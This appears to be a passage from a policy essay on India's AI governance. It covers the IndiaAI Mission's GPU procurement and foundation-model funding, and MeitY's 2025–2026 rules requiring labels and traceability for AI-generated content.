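Agrawal covered the IndiaAI Mission's spending in two stories in early 2025. In the first, *Govt eyes domestic AI models*, published on 31 January, Agrawal (2025) reported that the government would support large language models from Indian companies. Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had demonstrated a model that reportedly cost $6 million, compared with about $100 million for similar American ones, and US technology companies had lost a trillion dollars in market value. Vaishnaw said that efficient algorithms would let India produce a "world-class" model within months, and that six startups could release foundation models within ten months.

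Agrawal explained to general readers that a foundation model learns broad patterns from very large datasets, and that developers can then adapt it to tasks from writing code to analysing scientific papers. The government later chose twelve teams from more than 500 proposals, according to PIB. The teams included Sarvam AI and a consortium at IIT Bombay, a leading Indian engineering institute.

The second story, *10 Firms to Provide 14,000 GPUs* (Agrawal, 2025), is more useful to a reader who wants to check the government's claims. It follows the bidding to supply graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Ten companies had proposed to provide 18,693 of them. On 30 January the ministry announced the lowest bid for each type of chip and gave the bidders until 14 February to match it. They did so for only about 14,000 chips, roughly a quarter fewer than they had proposed.

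Companies such as Yotta Data Services and Tata Communications already had just over 10,000 of the remaining chips. Others, including Jio Platforms, still had to buy about 4,000. Agrawal's figures came from one senior official who did not want to be named, and they show how much of the promised computing power was available. Vipra's article, written in early 2025, still described the government as about to offer subsidised access to 18,000 chips.

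The mission has since grown to more than 38,000 chips, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, which puts its budget at 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion). Vipra reports that the government set aside around 50 billion rupees for chips, and that it planned to buy its own cluster before deciding to subsidise companies' purchases.

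### Labels on synthetic content

In October 2025, MeitY proposed the regulation that Vaishnaw had promised in November 2023, an amendment to the IT Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. A label on an image or video would have had to cover at least 10 percent of the visible area. The Election Commission set the same minimum for political parties' campaign material. Agrawal, who by then had her own newsletter, posted about both measures that month.

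A label covering a fixed share of the picture is easy to check, because a regulator can measure it and a company knows when it has complied. But a banner over a tenth of the picture is a heavy requirement for an advertisement or satire that is unlikely to fool anyone.

As Singh (2026) noted in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, MeitY dropped the figure from the final rules of February 2026, which require only that the label be prominent. This gives designers more freedom, but companies and officials can now disagree about what counts as prominent. The rules also exempt routine edits made in good faith, changes that improve accessibility and some educational uses.

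Companies must also record where synthetic material came from and proactively detect, block and label it, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) says that the labelling duty applies to intermediaries that offer tools for creating such content as well as those that spread it. The rules now state that synthetic content counts as "information", which Singh says closed a gap in the earlier law. If so, Chandrasekhar had weak grounds for treating the existing rules as sufficient in 2024.

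The labelling duty still would not apply to Gemini's answer about Modi, which started the dispute, because that answer was text and the duty covers audio, images and video that look real. An amendment to the rules also cannot settle whether a company is an intermediary for what its own model writes, because the Act defines "intermediary".

In the spring of 2026 MeitY proposed draft amendments that would widen the labelling duties, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026), which also records the creation of an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the drafts would require a clear disclosure at the start of AI-generated audio and make platforms embed permanent identifiers that trace content to the system that made it. The Editors Guild and Digipub called for the "unconditional withdrawal" of the drafts, which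 they regarded as a threat to press freedom. In August the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that companies already had to label permitted AI-generated content clearly and give it traceable metadata, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).
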